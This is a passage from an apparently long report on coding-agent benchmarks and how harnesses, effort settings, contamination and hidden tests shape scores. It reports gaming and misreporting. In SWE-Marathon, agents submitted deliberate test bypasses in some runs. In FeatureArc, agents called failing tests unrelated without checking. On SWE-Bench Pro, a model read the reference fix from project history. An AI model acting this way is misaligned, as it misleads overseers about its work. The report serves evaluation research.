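| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% |
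| Average of all ten agents | 62.7% | 28.5% |

Some decline is unavoidable, because a whole feature requires several successes in a row. When all earlier stages had passed, the agents passed the next one 70.1% of the time. If that rate applied to every later stage, the chance of completing a feature with $n$ stages would be

$$0.627 \times 0.701^{\,n-1}$$

This gives 44% for two stages, close to the 44.4% of two-stage features that the agents completed. For five stages it gives 15%, but the agents completed only 1.5% of the features with five or more. Something besides the number of stages must therefore make the longest features harder. Their individual stages may be more difficult, for example, or the final tests may catch faults that the stage tests miss.

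Failure at one stage usually led to failure at the next. Agents passed the fail-to-pass tests in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Task difficulty explains little of this gap, which was nearly as wide (72.6% against 29.0%) among agents working on the same stage of the same task. Weaker agents fail more often at every stage, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The logs provide more direct evidence that earlier defects contributed to later failures. Three language models read them and traced 72.9% of the failed later stages at least partly to an earlier defect, and a human reviewer agreed with them on all 90 sampled cases.

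In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents never noticed the earlier error. They noticed it in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of these stages passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When an agent's last test failed, the agent usually said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed beforehand, but it checked this against the starting code in only 23 of 321 cases.

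These results suggest that a user who only reported failed stages could prevent much of the loss. Running each later stage twice, once from the agent's code and once from the reference version, could measure the effect of the agents' own mistakes. According to *FeatureArc*, EvoCode-Bench, another benchmark with stages, does include runs that start from reference code.

*Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) has the same basic design with much larger stages. Each stage has a budget of several hours, and the reference solutions run to tens of thousands of lines. SWE-EVO takes its tasks from release notes, the lists of changes that a project publishes with a new version. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-EVO has 48 tasks, all in one programming language.

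### Multi-hour tasks and whole programs

SWE-Marathon consists of 20 tasks that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. In eight, the agent must reproduce or extend existing software, for example by rewriting Kubernetes (a system for managing programs across many servers) in another language. In five, it must build a working copy of a product such as Slack. Another five involve machine learning, and two involve making a calculation faster or better. The agent has two to ten hours, depending on the task, and is not told the limit.

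Grading differs by task. A C compiler (a program that turns C code into a form a computer can run) has to match an established compiler on 896 tests. Some machine learning tasks also have a speed requirement. For four of the product copies, a second agent uses the finished interface and scores how well it works, and the final score is the lower of that score and the test score. Most tasks let the agent run some visible tests while it works, but the result depends on stricter hidden tests.

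Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, five times on every task. None succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. A language model then classified 526 failures from ten of the tasks. In 42% of them the agent had submitted code that did not work, and in 31% it had run out of time. Only the latter could have been helped by a longer limit. Another 15% involved attempts to cheat the grading. In 10.2% of all 1,300 runs, the agent submitted a deliberate bypass of the tests, but none of the bypasses that the researchers identified earned credit.

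Long runs were not more successful than short ones. Within each task, Desai and colleagues ranked the runs by how much text the model had read and written. The 20% of runs with the least text passed 11.3% of the time, and the 20% with the most passed 8.3% of the time. Many long runs also repeated the same command. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as these repetitions grew longer. Desai and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour gets worse during a long run. But an agent that is stuck on a hard problem will also repeat itself, so the repetition may not be what causes the failure.

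*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation. The agent has to write new source code from scratch that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which converts video and audio, and the database SQLite. The median program has 8,635 lines of code.

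To create the tests, an agent ran each original program on many inputs and recorded the program's behaviour. A typical task has 770 tests. They check only how the new program behaves, so the agent being evaluated needs no function signatures and can choose the programming language, files and functions. It can also run a command on the original program to see what result a test might require.

None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested resolved a single task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. These results are from May 2026, before the release of the strongest current models. Requiring every test to pass is even stricter here than on FeatureBench. With 770 tests, a solution with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each one would still fail the task more than half the time. But this requirement cannot be the main reason for the low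 scores, because so few solutions reached even 95%.

Lack of time was not the reason either, since the agents submitted before the six-hour limit in 98.1% of the runs. GPT 5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands and wrote nearly all of its code in one edit. Its score may reflect stopping early as much as an inability to do the work, and a harness that required more testing might have raised it.

A benchmark's main score cannot rank agents that all score 0. FrontierSWE v2, released in September 2026, avoids this problem by giving partial credit. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the benchmark has 34 tasks that run for up to 20 hours each, and every attempt is scored from 0 to 100%.

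SWE-Marathon and ProgramBench show that agents from early to mid-2026 could rarely finish very large projects alone. They do not isolate the effect of duration, because the type of work and the number of tests also changed. FeatureArc gives better evidence of that effect because it compares each agent's success on the first request with its success on the whole sequence of requests.

### Larger patches and other languages

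*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) keeps the basic procedure of SWE-bench but changes the tasks. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each is based on a pair of consecutive commits in which the second fixed a bug or added a feature and came with new tests. The benchmark excludes trivial edits, and its average reference patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 14.3 lines for SWE-bench Verified. No project supplies more than 100 tasks, so none can dominate the score as Django does in Verified.

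People also rewrote each task description to include a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where the tests need them, the names of functions and classes. This detail makes the grading fairer, as FEA-Bench's signatures do, but Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it may also make the tasks more prescriptive than real work.

The tasks form three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
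| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases from startups | Scale AI keeps the tasks private but publishes scores |

Scale AI, which made the benchmark, holds back the second set so that it can later check whether models have overfitted to the public one. The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons, but the licences don't guarantee this because the code is still on the public internet.

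When SWE-bench Pro launched in September 2025, GPT-5 had the best score on the public set, at 23.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 22.7%. Both had scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Newer models have done much better on Pro, and later audits found faults in some of its tests.

Longer patches are an obvious reason for the low launch scores, but the projects, languages and descriptions also differed. All the models ran in the same harness, SWE-agent. Deng and colleagues used a language model to examine the failures and found that GPT-5 had submitted no patch in 63% of its failed runs, nearly always because of tool-use errors. Part of its low score may therefore come from a poor fit with SWE-agent.

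Most models did better in Python and Go than in JavaScript and TypeScript. A few difficult projects could explain this gap, because the public set has only 11 projects across all four languages and results varied greatly by project. On some projects every model scored below 10%, while on others certain models exceeded 50%.

SWE-bench Multilingual stays closer to the original format of resolving single issues. It has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages, according to SWE-bench, so a single project has less influence on the total. SWE-bench's *multilingual leaderboard* lists 42 to 44 tasks each for Go, Java, PHP, Ruby and Rust, 43 for JavaScript and TypeScript together, 30 for C and 12 for C++. Scores for individual languages are therefore rough, and one C++ task is worth more than eight percentage points of the C++ score. None of the tasks are in Python, so comparing an agent's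 Python score with its score in the other languages requires a separate benchmark, whose tasks may be easier.

Most of these languages are popular, and models will have been trained on a great deal of code in each. *BC-Bench* tests a rare language, AL, which companies use to adapt Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and inventory software. A GitHub search in February 2026 found about 2.4 million Python repositories and 338 AL repositories under a common open-source licence. The benchmark's 101 tasks are bug fixes from two Microsoft repositories, one private and one public.

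The fixes in BC-Bench are small, with a median of nine changed lines, so patch size does not explain a low score. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code resolved 68.5% of the tasks on average over five runs, and 49.5% of them in all five. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the time was 80.9%. By default, the agents on BC-Bench also could not compile their code or run tests, which put them at a disadvantage.

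A strong model can evidently write valid code in a language it has seldom seen, such as AL, and struggles more with a large, specialised program. When Opus 4.6 ran in GitHub Copilot, another harness, only 5.7% of its failed runs produced a patch that would not build. In 47.7% of the failed runs, the agent edited the wrong file or the wrong part of the right file, and in 44.3% it found the right place but made the wrong change. The researchers examined the 22 tasks behind this last group and blamed misuse of the language or its built-in functions in only two. Of the other 20, half were incomplete fixes and half were mistakes about how the business software should behave.

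*BC-Bench* also found that progress elsewhere did not always carry over to AL. GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro, but in a second BC-Bench evaluation, in which agents write a test that would have caught a known bug, the two models scored 45.3% and 44.0%. A difference this small could easily be chance, though with only 101 tasks the evaluation could also have missed a modest improvement. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

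### Private code

SWE-Bench Pro's launch scores from September 2025 allow a comparison between public code and private code, which a model could not have read on the public internet:

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
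| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Every model scored lower on the commercial set, but not every drop is large enough to rule out chance. If each task is treated as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's drop is about 3 to 14 points. For Opus 4.1, the interval runs from a half-point gain to a 10-point drop. The real uncertainty is larger, because tasks from the same codebase tend to share difficulties and the commercial set has only 18 codebases.

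Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of company code. This is plausible, since they describe the private projects as having complicated build systems and many layers of dependencies. But their detailed figures on languages and task types cover only the public set, so the commercial tasks might differ in those ways too.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports on newer models. The company licensed private codebases from businesses and made ten tasks from them. (Its benchmark, Real-SWE, has no connection to Kim and colleagues' RealSWE, which uses public code.) In one task, the agent has to repair a billing system that is sending invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others rely on an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Some customers are exempt whichever arrangement the business uses. The agent has to apply the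 right rule to each invoice, handle addresses that the tax service rejects, and report completed sales back to the service.

Eight agents attempted each task eight times. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code resolved the most runs, 31 of 80 (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra followed with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol was last with 16.2%. Vals AI reported a best score of 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified for the same month.

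Eighty runs are far less informative than 80 different tasks would be. Suppose there are $m$ tasks with $k$ runs each, and let $p_j$ be the agent's chance of resolving task $j$. If the tasks are a random sample of some larger body of work, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from the agent's true average on that work) is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of } p_j}{m} + \frac{\text{average of } p_j(1-p_j)}{mk}}$$

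Extra runs reduce only the second term. If all ten tasks were equally hard for Fable 5.1, the standard error would be 5.4 points and the 95% interval would be about 28% to 50%. If the agent nearly always succeeded on some tasks and nearly always failed on the others, the standard error would be about 15 points and the interval would be 9% to 69%. The actual standard error is probably between these two values.

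The best available agents could not reliably complete these ten tasks, so a score near 100% on Verified does not guarantee success on a company's own code. The results cannot establish how often agents succeed on private code in general, which would require many more companies and a representative selection of tasks.

The ranking is only slightly more reliable. All the agents attempted the same tasks, which removes some of the luck, but Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by four runs, which could come from a single task. It leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 18 runs, which must come from at least three tasks.

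The results also don't show that the tasks were hard because the code was private. Specific Labs describes its instructions as slightly underspecified, and many tasks involve databases, outside services and several parts of an application. An agent might do just as badly on a public project with the same demands.

### What could explain a lower score

An agent may score lower in a new setting because the tasks are harder, because its skills don't generalise well to unfamiliar code, or because training contamination raised its older score and affects the new benchmark less. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement calls the commercial leaderboard "a measure of true generalization". That would be true only if the commercial tasks were as hard as the public ones and contamination had not affected the public scores.

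To check whether one set of tasks is harder than the other, researchers could match the tasks by size and language. They could also pay engineers who know neither codebase to do a sample from each set. If the engineers took about as long on both samples and the agents still did worse on one set, greater difficulty would probably not be the reason.

Contamination requires a comparison in which the tasks stay the same and the model's exposure to them changes. The public and held-out sets of SWE-Bench Pro are well suited to this. Take one model trained before the public tasks came out and one trained afterwards. The newer model will probably be better on both sets. If it has also learned from the published tasks, its gain on the public set should be larger:

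$$\text{effect of publication} = (\text{public}_{\text{new}} - \text{public}_{\text{old}}) - (\text{held-out}_{\text{new}} - \text{held-out}_{\text{old}})$$

For example, if a newer model gained 30 points on the public set and 22 on the held-out set, the estimated effect would be 8 points. The launch results don't include held-out scores, so they can't be used to calculate this estimate. The method would also miss earlier exposure, because both sets come from open-source projects whose fixes were already online.

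Fresh tasks, with solutions written after a model's training ended, can help detect whether the model was exposed to older tasks during training. *SWE-rebench* (2025) continually collects such tasks in Python. It compared models' results on them with those on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that contamination might have inflated some of the Verified scores. But fresh tasks may also be harder, so the comparison needs older tasks of similar difficulty, preferably from the same projects. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the makers of DeepSWE took another approach and wrote problems from scratch.

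Changing the programming language while keeping the task can also separate memory from skill. Yang and colleagues did this with ProgramBench by forbidding agents to use the original program's language, so an agent that had memorised the source code could no longer copy it directly. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, those of the three GPT models rose by 4.2%, and the other four hardly changed. This is evidence against direct copying as a main source of the scores for most of the models, but it is not conclusive. The rule also led agents to use Python more often, in 51% of these runs compared with 36% before. If they are better at Python, that advantage could have hidden a drop in scores from no longer copying memorised code.

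For private code, the most useful comparison would match commercial tasks from SWE-Bench Pro with held-out open-source tasks of similar size, language and difficulty. Neither set is public, so the benchmark's release could not have favoured one over the other. If scores still differed, the model may have read the open-source projects during training, or company code may be unusual in ways that confuse agents. If one of the startups that supplied the commercial tasks later published its code, researchers could test models trained before and after that date on its tasks, using the other startups' tasks as a control. A larger gain on the published code would suggest that the newer models had seen it in training.

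## How instructions, tools and effort settings change the score

A score can change considerably while the model and the tasks stay the same. Claude Opus 4.5 has at least four published scores on SWE-Bench Pro. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports 45.9% in Scale AI's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives 51.4% in a third harness and 51.6% as Anthropic's own figure.

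Besides the harness, a score depends on the task description, the effort setting, and limits such as time and memory. Some of these conditions affect it much more than others.

### Short requests and detailed interfaces

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks whose instructions are written like the short messages engineers send each other. In one task, the agent receives a 549-character message about a database log that keeps growing for hours until someone restarts the system. The agent has to find the cause and fix it without being told which file or function to change.

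One SWE-Bench Pro task is to add Google Books as a source of book data for the online catalogue Open Library. The instructions are 6,008 characters long. They name four functions and two classes, give the file for each, and specify what to do if Google returns several matches for one book. An engineer given only the general request would have to make these decisions alone.

Like FEA-Bench's signatures, the detail lets tests written in advance call the new code. Henry Ehrenberg, who led the work on Senior SWE-Bench, gives an example from Harbor, a program for running benchmarks. A programmer added support for multi-step tasks and made Harbor look for a folder named `steps`, but `phases` would have worked just as well. A test that creates a `steps` folder would reject every solution that looks for a different name. Giving the agent the name fixes this, but if the instructions specify every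 such choice, the agent has little left to design.

Long instructions can be unclear too. *TestJack* (2026) classified 29 of DeepSWE's 113 task descriptions as underspecified, meaning that at least one requirement was ambiguous.

### FeatureBench with less and more information

Zhou and colleagues varied the information that agents received on a random subset of 30 FeatureBench tasks. In one experiment, they removed the function signatures and the instructions for calling the code. In another, they kept both and also showed agents the grading tests.

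| Information given to the agent | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Description without interfaces | 3.3% (1 of 30) | 16.7% (5 of 30) |
| Description with interfaces | 10.0% (3 of 30) | 20.0% (6 of 30) |
| Description, interfaces and tests | 60.0% (18 of 30) | 63.3% (19 of 30) |

Removing the interfaces reduced the number of resolved tasks by only two for one model and one for the other, which Zhou and colleagues call a marked decline. GPT-5.1-Codex also resolved five tasks with the interfaces in place, before an engineer revised the descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro resolved only three tasks with the interfaces, so its score could not have fallen by more than three tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the interfaces help. The RealSWE results are better evidence that descriptions matter, since they cover 381 tasks and scores fell when Kim and colleagues shortened the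 text.

The hidden tests call functions by name, so it is surprising that any task survived the removal. The remaining code may still contain the names of some deleted functions, and a model may have memorized others from a public project.

Showing GPT-5.1-Codex the tests raised the number of tasks it resolved from six to 19, and chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Even in the least favourable case, where the 19 tasks include none of the original six, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 6 would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

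It is less clear how the tests helped the agents. The tests specify exactly what the code must do, and an agent that runs them can find and fix its last few errors, which matters a lot when failing one test out of sixty means a score of 0. But an agent can also write code that passes the visible tests and fails on other inputs. Showing agents half of the tests and grading on the other half would help separate these explanations. Until someone does this, the 60% figure is better read as the share of tasks on which the models could pass known tests than as the share of features they could build.

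### Tests written to fit each submission

Senior SWE-Bench tries to keep instructions short without rejecting unexpected designs. For its feature tasks, part of the grading happens only after the agent has chosen an interface:

1. **Write a recipe.** An expert describes what to check without fixing the interface. For the Harbor task, one recipe checks that several steps run in order and that their results are combined correctly.
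2. **Adapt the tests.** A validation agent, which is Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent, reads the recipe and the submitted patch. It then writes test scripts that use the names and interfaces in that patch.
3. **Review the tests.** Another language model checks the scripts and can ask for a revision. It can also discard the attempt if the tests are invalid or seem designed to help the submission pass.
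4. **Run the tests.** The scripts run on several inputs, with no language model involved.

Ordinary tests still cover behaviour whose interface is already fixed, such as whether Harbor can run its existing single-step tasks.

When instructions are short, benchmark designers also have to decide which unstated requirements a test may enforce. Snorkel AI allows two kinds. The first is a practice that the rest of the project follows and that affects how the code works, such as using the existing login system. The second is good general practice where no reasonable alternative exists. For example, a web service that could return 20 million items has to limit the number in each reply, even if the instructions don't mention a limit.

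This method adds a new source of grading error because it uses different tests for different submissions. A test script written for a certain web address or data format can reject a correct solution, and a lenient script can accept a faulty one. Two equally good agents could therefore get different scores because one chose a design that was harder for the validation agent to test.

To guard against this, Snorkel AI runs the validation three times on the reference patch and three times on an empty one. It keeps a task only if the reference passes every time and the empty patch never does. But three runs cannot rule out a fairly unreliable test. If validation wrongly rejects the reference with probability $e$, the chance that it passes all three runs is

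$$(1-e)^3$$

With $e = 0.2$ this is 51%, so a task that rejects correct work one time in five would be kept about half the time. The reference solution and the empty patch are also the easiest cases to grade. Testing several different correct designs, and solutions with one subtle fault, would give more information about the errors that affect scores. Snorkel AI tests multiple reference solutions and has experts review the tasks.

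The additional grading adds a median of 11% to running time and 6% to token costs, and Snorkel AI discards fewer than 5% of attempts. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 passed the correctness checks in 62.1% of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 61.8%. For the main ranking, language models must also approve the quality of the code, and Opus 5.5 led that ranking with 39.3%.

Each task also has a guided version with extra hints. In July, about half of the tasks had a success rate of zero by the stricter standard, but agents had solved about 95 of the 100 in their guided versions. The two figures may be based on different standards of success, so they don't measure the effect of the hints precisely, but they show that few of the tasks are impossible.

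Scores on the benchmark have also shifted for unchanged models. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.1% in July and 34.7% in November, and Grok 4.5 rose from 17.2% to 23.2%. Two models from different companies are unlikely to have both gained about six points by chance, so the tasks, the grading or the settings probably changed.

### Changing the harness

GPT-4 Turbo's score on the original SWE-bench rose almost tenfold when a harness ran it in a loop. Differences between the mature harnesses of 2026 are usually much smaller, and some are no larger than the differences between two runs of the same harness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points under an unchanged setup.

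Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of switching harnesses with that of rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 longest tasks in Verified, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness, while switching the model changed 26%. No harness scored highest with every model. On the rest of the benchmark, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

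Some pairings of model and harness did produce large effects, and a harness that raises one model's score may not change another's, or may lower it. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of each response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response hit the limit, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended when a response hit the limit, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 long tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

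*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Three models each ran in three harnesses. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in task outcomes, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. Both shares are small partly because all nine scores were between 84% and 98%, which left little variation to explain.

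Harnesses also matter when the model runs short of working memory. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) at a time and compared two versions of a harness. One kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old outputs and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model completely solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Most current models can handle far more text at once, so this result is of little use for predicting their usual scores.

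Harnesses with similar scores can differ in cost. In Liu and Han's experiments, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, without a detectable improvement. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions at every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But sending fewer of these tokens per step doesn't always make a harness cheaper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took more steps in mini-SWE-agent and used more tokens overall.

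### One model at several effort settings

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two Claude models at three settings on 25 hard repository tasks, all in Claude Code:

| Effort | Opus 5: tasks resolved | Opus 5: cost per resolved task | Sonnet 5: tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 of 25 | $0.75 | 12 of 25 |
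| High | 18 of 25 | $1.89 | 19 of 25 |
| Extra high | 16 of 25 | $3.62 | 17 of 25 |

Spending almost five times as much did not measurably improve Opus 5's score. Sonnet 5 may have benefited from the first increase, but 25 tasks, each run once, are weak evidence. When the researchers reran ten tasks that only one of two settings had resolved, both settings resolved six of them.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found that a model can solve new tasks at a higher effort setting but fail others that it solved at a lower one. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra high effort that it had failed at high effort, and failed eight that it had solved. Each task ran only once per setting, so these changes could be due to chance. The increase in cost is clearer. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the model solved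 at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high, and the average number of model calls almost doubled.

The benefit of extra effort on SWE-Bench Pro came partly from finding the reference fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the commit containing the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. After Sun and colleagues removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Comparisons of effort settings therefore require an environment where the model can't access the reference fix.

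More effort can also hurt when a benchmark penalises unnecessary edits. FrontierCode, for example, expects the smallest sufficient change. According to a FrontierCode developer quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, Opus 5 changed a single character in one task at its lowest effort setting, but reorganised the surrounding code at extra high.

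In other kinds of work, effort can make a large difference. On the office tasks in *CoworkerBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.3 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, while the cost per run rose from $0.33 to $2.55. Effort labels are also not comparable across models. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort passed 55.1% of the time with about six reasoning tokens per run, while Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort passed 55.3% of the time with over 41,000. Running every model on "high" therefore does not equalise reasoning or cost, and a graph of score against cost gives a fairer comparison.

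### Steps, time and hardware

Zhou and colleagues also varied the maximum number of steps in OpenHands on their 30-task subset:

| Maximum steps | Gemini 3 Pro: tasks resolved | Gemini 3 Pro: tests passed | Qwen3-Coder: tasks resolved | Qwen3-Coder: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 22.9% | 1 | 28.9% |
| 100 | 2 | 43.8% | 1 | 30.4% |
| 500 | 3 | 45.1% | 2 | 38.3% |

They conclude that most of the benefit comes by 100 steps. This fits Gemini 3 Pro's results, where the share of tests passed nearly doubled between 50 and 100 steps. But Qwen3-Coder gained more between 100 and 500 steps than between 50 and 100. Each model resolved only one more task at 500 steps, which is too little to show an effect on the resolved rate.

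Limits on cost and turns may have had a much larger effect on SWE-Bench Pro. At launch, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 17.6% of the public tasks in SWE-agent and GPT-5 resolved 23.3%. A later leaderboard from Deng and colleagues used the same models and harness, with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored 42.7% and GPT-5 scored 36.3%, which reversed their order. Other settings may also have changed between the two sets of runs.

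Other evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro use different limits. CAIS allows 100 minutes per task, and Dan and colleagues allow 50 on their repaired version. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit in 78 of 642 runs, but 65 of those 78 still passed with the code it had written by then.

The computing resources available to an agent can affect its score, because agents install software and run tests while they work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limit than at the strictest level, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended amount.

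Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut crashes from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score did not change by more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Raising it further reduced crashes by only 1.6 percentage points but increased the score by almost 4, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data science packages, which exhausted the memory under a strict limit. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory.

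SWE-bench was less sensitive to hardware than Terminal-Bench. Across ten runs per task, scores on 227 of its tasks were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluations' resources are documented and matched. That threshold is sensible for hardware differences on Terminal-Bench and probably cautious for those on SWE-bench, but variation between runs alone can exceed 3 points.

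### A common harness or each developer's own

CAIS runs every model in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. To check this choice, it also ran OpenAI's models in Codex and compared its results with the developers' figures:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex, run by CAIS | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not applicable | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not applicable | 51.6% |
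| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in the common harness, but GPT-5.4 led by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures.

A common harness gives every model the same tools and prompts, so engineering work on one company's product cannot inflate its model's score. SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent for this reason. Snorkel AI does too. It found that Claude Code and Codex did somewhat better with their developers' models, but not by enough to list those results separately. A simple public harness is also easier for others to rerun.

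But identical tools can suit one model better than another. OpenAI's models scored between 4 and 25 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, with the largest gap for the older GPT-5, while the Claude models scored about as well as Anthropic reported or better. Using a developer's own harness avoids this problem and is closer to what customers use. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* argues that measuring the best available performance requires products such as Claude Code, though this makes results somewhat less reproducible. These products also change constantly, and a developer can choose the settings that give its model the best score.

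A company choosing a model for its own software learns more from tests that run every model in the same harness, ideally one close to its own, while a programmer choosing between Claude Code and Codex should compare the finished products. To support a general claim that one model is better at coding, evaluators should run both kinds of test. If the models' ranking reverses between the two, as it did here, evaluators should name the harness when they make the claim.

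Under either approach, readers need the following information:

- **Model and harness:** the exact versions, the effort setting, and any changes to the prompts or tools. SWE-bench warns that scores from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because the model issues its commands differently.
- **Tasks:** the benchmark version, the instructions the agent received, and the number of tasks scored. OpenAI ran only 477 of Verified's 500 tasks for two of its models. With a score of 70% on those, the score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.
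- **Limits:** the maximum steps, time, cost and context, and how the evaluators counted runs that reached them.
- **Hardware:** both the guaranteed resources and the point at which the system stops a task.
- **Access to answers:** whether the agent could reach the internet or the project's later history. Closing off both cut Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 87.1% to 73.0% in tests by Cursor, which makes a coding tool.
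- **Repetition and cost:** the number of runs per task, the spread between runs, and the average cost.

A report that uses a common harness should also show how often each model's commands failed for technical reasons, since frequent failures would suggest that the harness suits the model poorly. A report that uses a developer's own harness should say whether outsiders can run the same version and whether the developer chose the settings before seeing the scores.

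According to Epoch AI, each model on the DeepSWE leaderboard runs in mini-SWE-agent, without internet access, and has a separate entry for every effort setting tested. Each entry covers four runs of the full set of tasks and includes the average cost, output tokens and steps. Timeouts and full context windows count as failures, but faults at the model's provider are not counted.

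## How often hidden tests grade wrongly

Hidden tests can fail a correct solution (a false rejection) or pass an incorrect one (a false acceptance). A solution counts as correct here if it does what the task description asks and breaks nothing else, whether or not the project's maintainers would want the code.

### Why tests from a pull request make both errors

Contributors write tests to show that their own change works and to stop later changes from undoing it. They have little reason to consider other solutions, so their tests can require more than a particular function name or the wording of a warning. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs by themselves, describes a test that expects exactly two numbers for a version such as 2.18.1. The test would reject (2, 18, 1), which is equally correct.

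Correct solutions often differ from the developer's patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches were written differently, and some of them changed a different part of the program.

False acceptances arise because contributors test only the cases they think of. That is often good enough for the project, since the maintainers also read the code before merging it. In a benchmark, nobody reads the agent's code, so the tests alone have to catch every mistake. Wu and colleagues found that adding tests can expose missed faults but can also reject valid alternative solutions.

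### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

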